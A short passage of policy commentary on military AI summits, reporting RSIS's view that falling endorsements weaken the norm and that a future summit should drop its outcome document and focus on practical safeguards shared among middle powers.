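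A declaration with few endorsers can also weaken the norm it is meant to build. RSIS uses endorsements to gauge support for limits on military AI, and by that measure support has fallen. RSIS suggests that a fourth summit, if any country offers to host one, should drop the outcome document and work on putting safeguards into practice. That would suit the middle powers, which could compare test methods and train each other's lawyers without asking the United States or China to sign anything. It would do little about the most dangerous systems, because the states that refused to sign own most of them.
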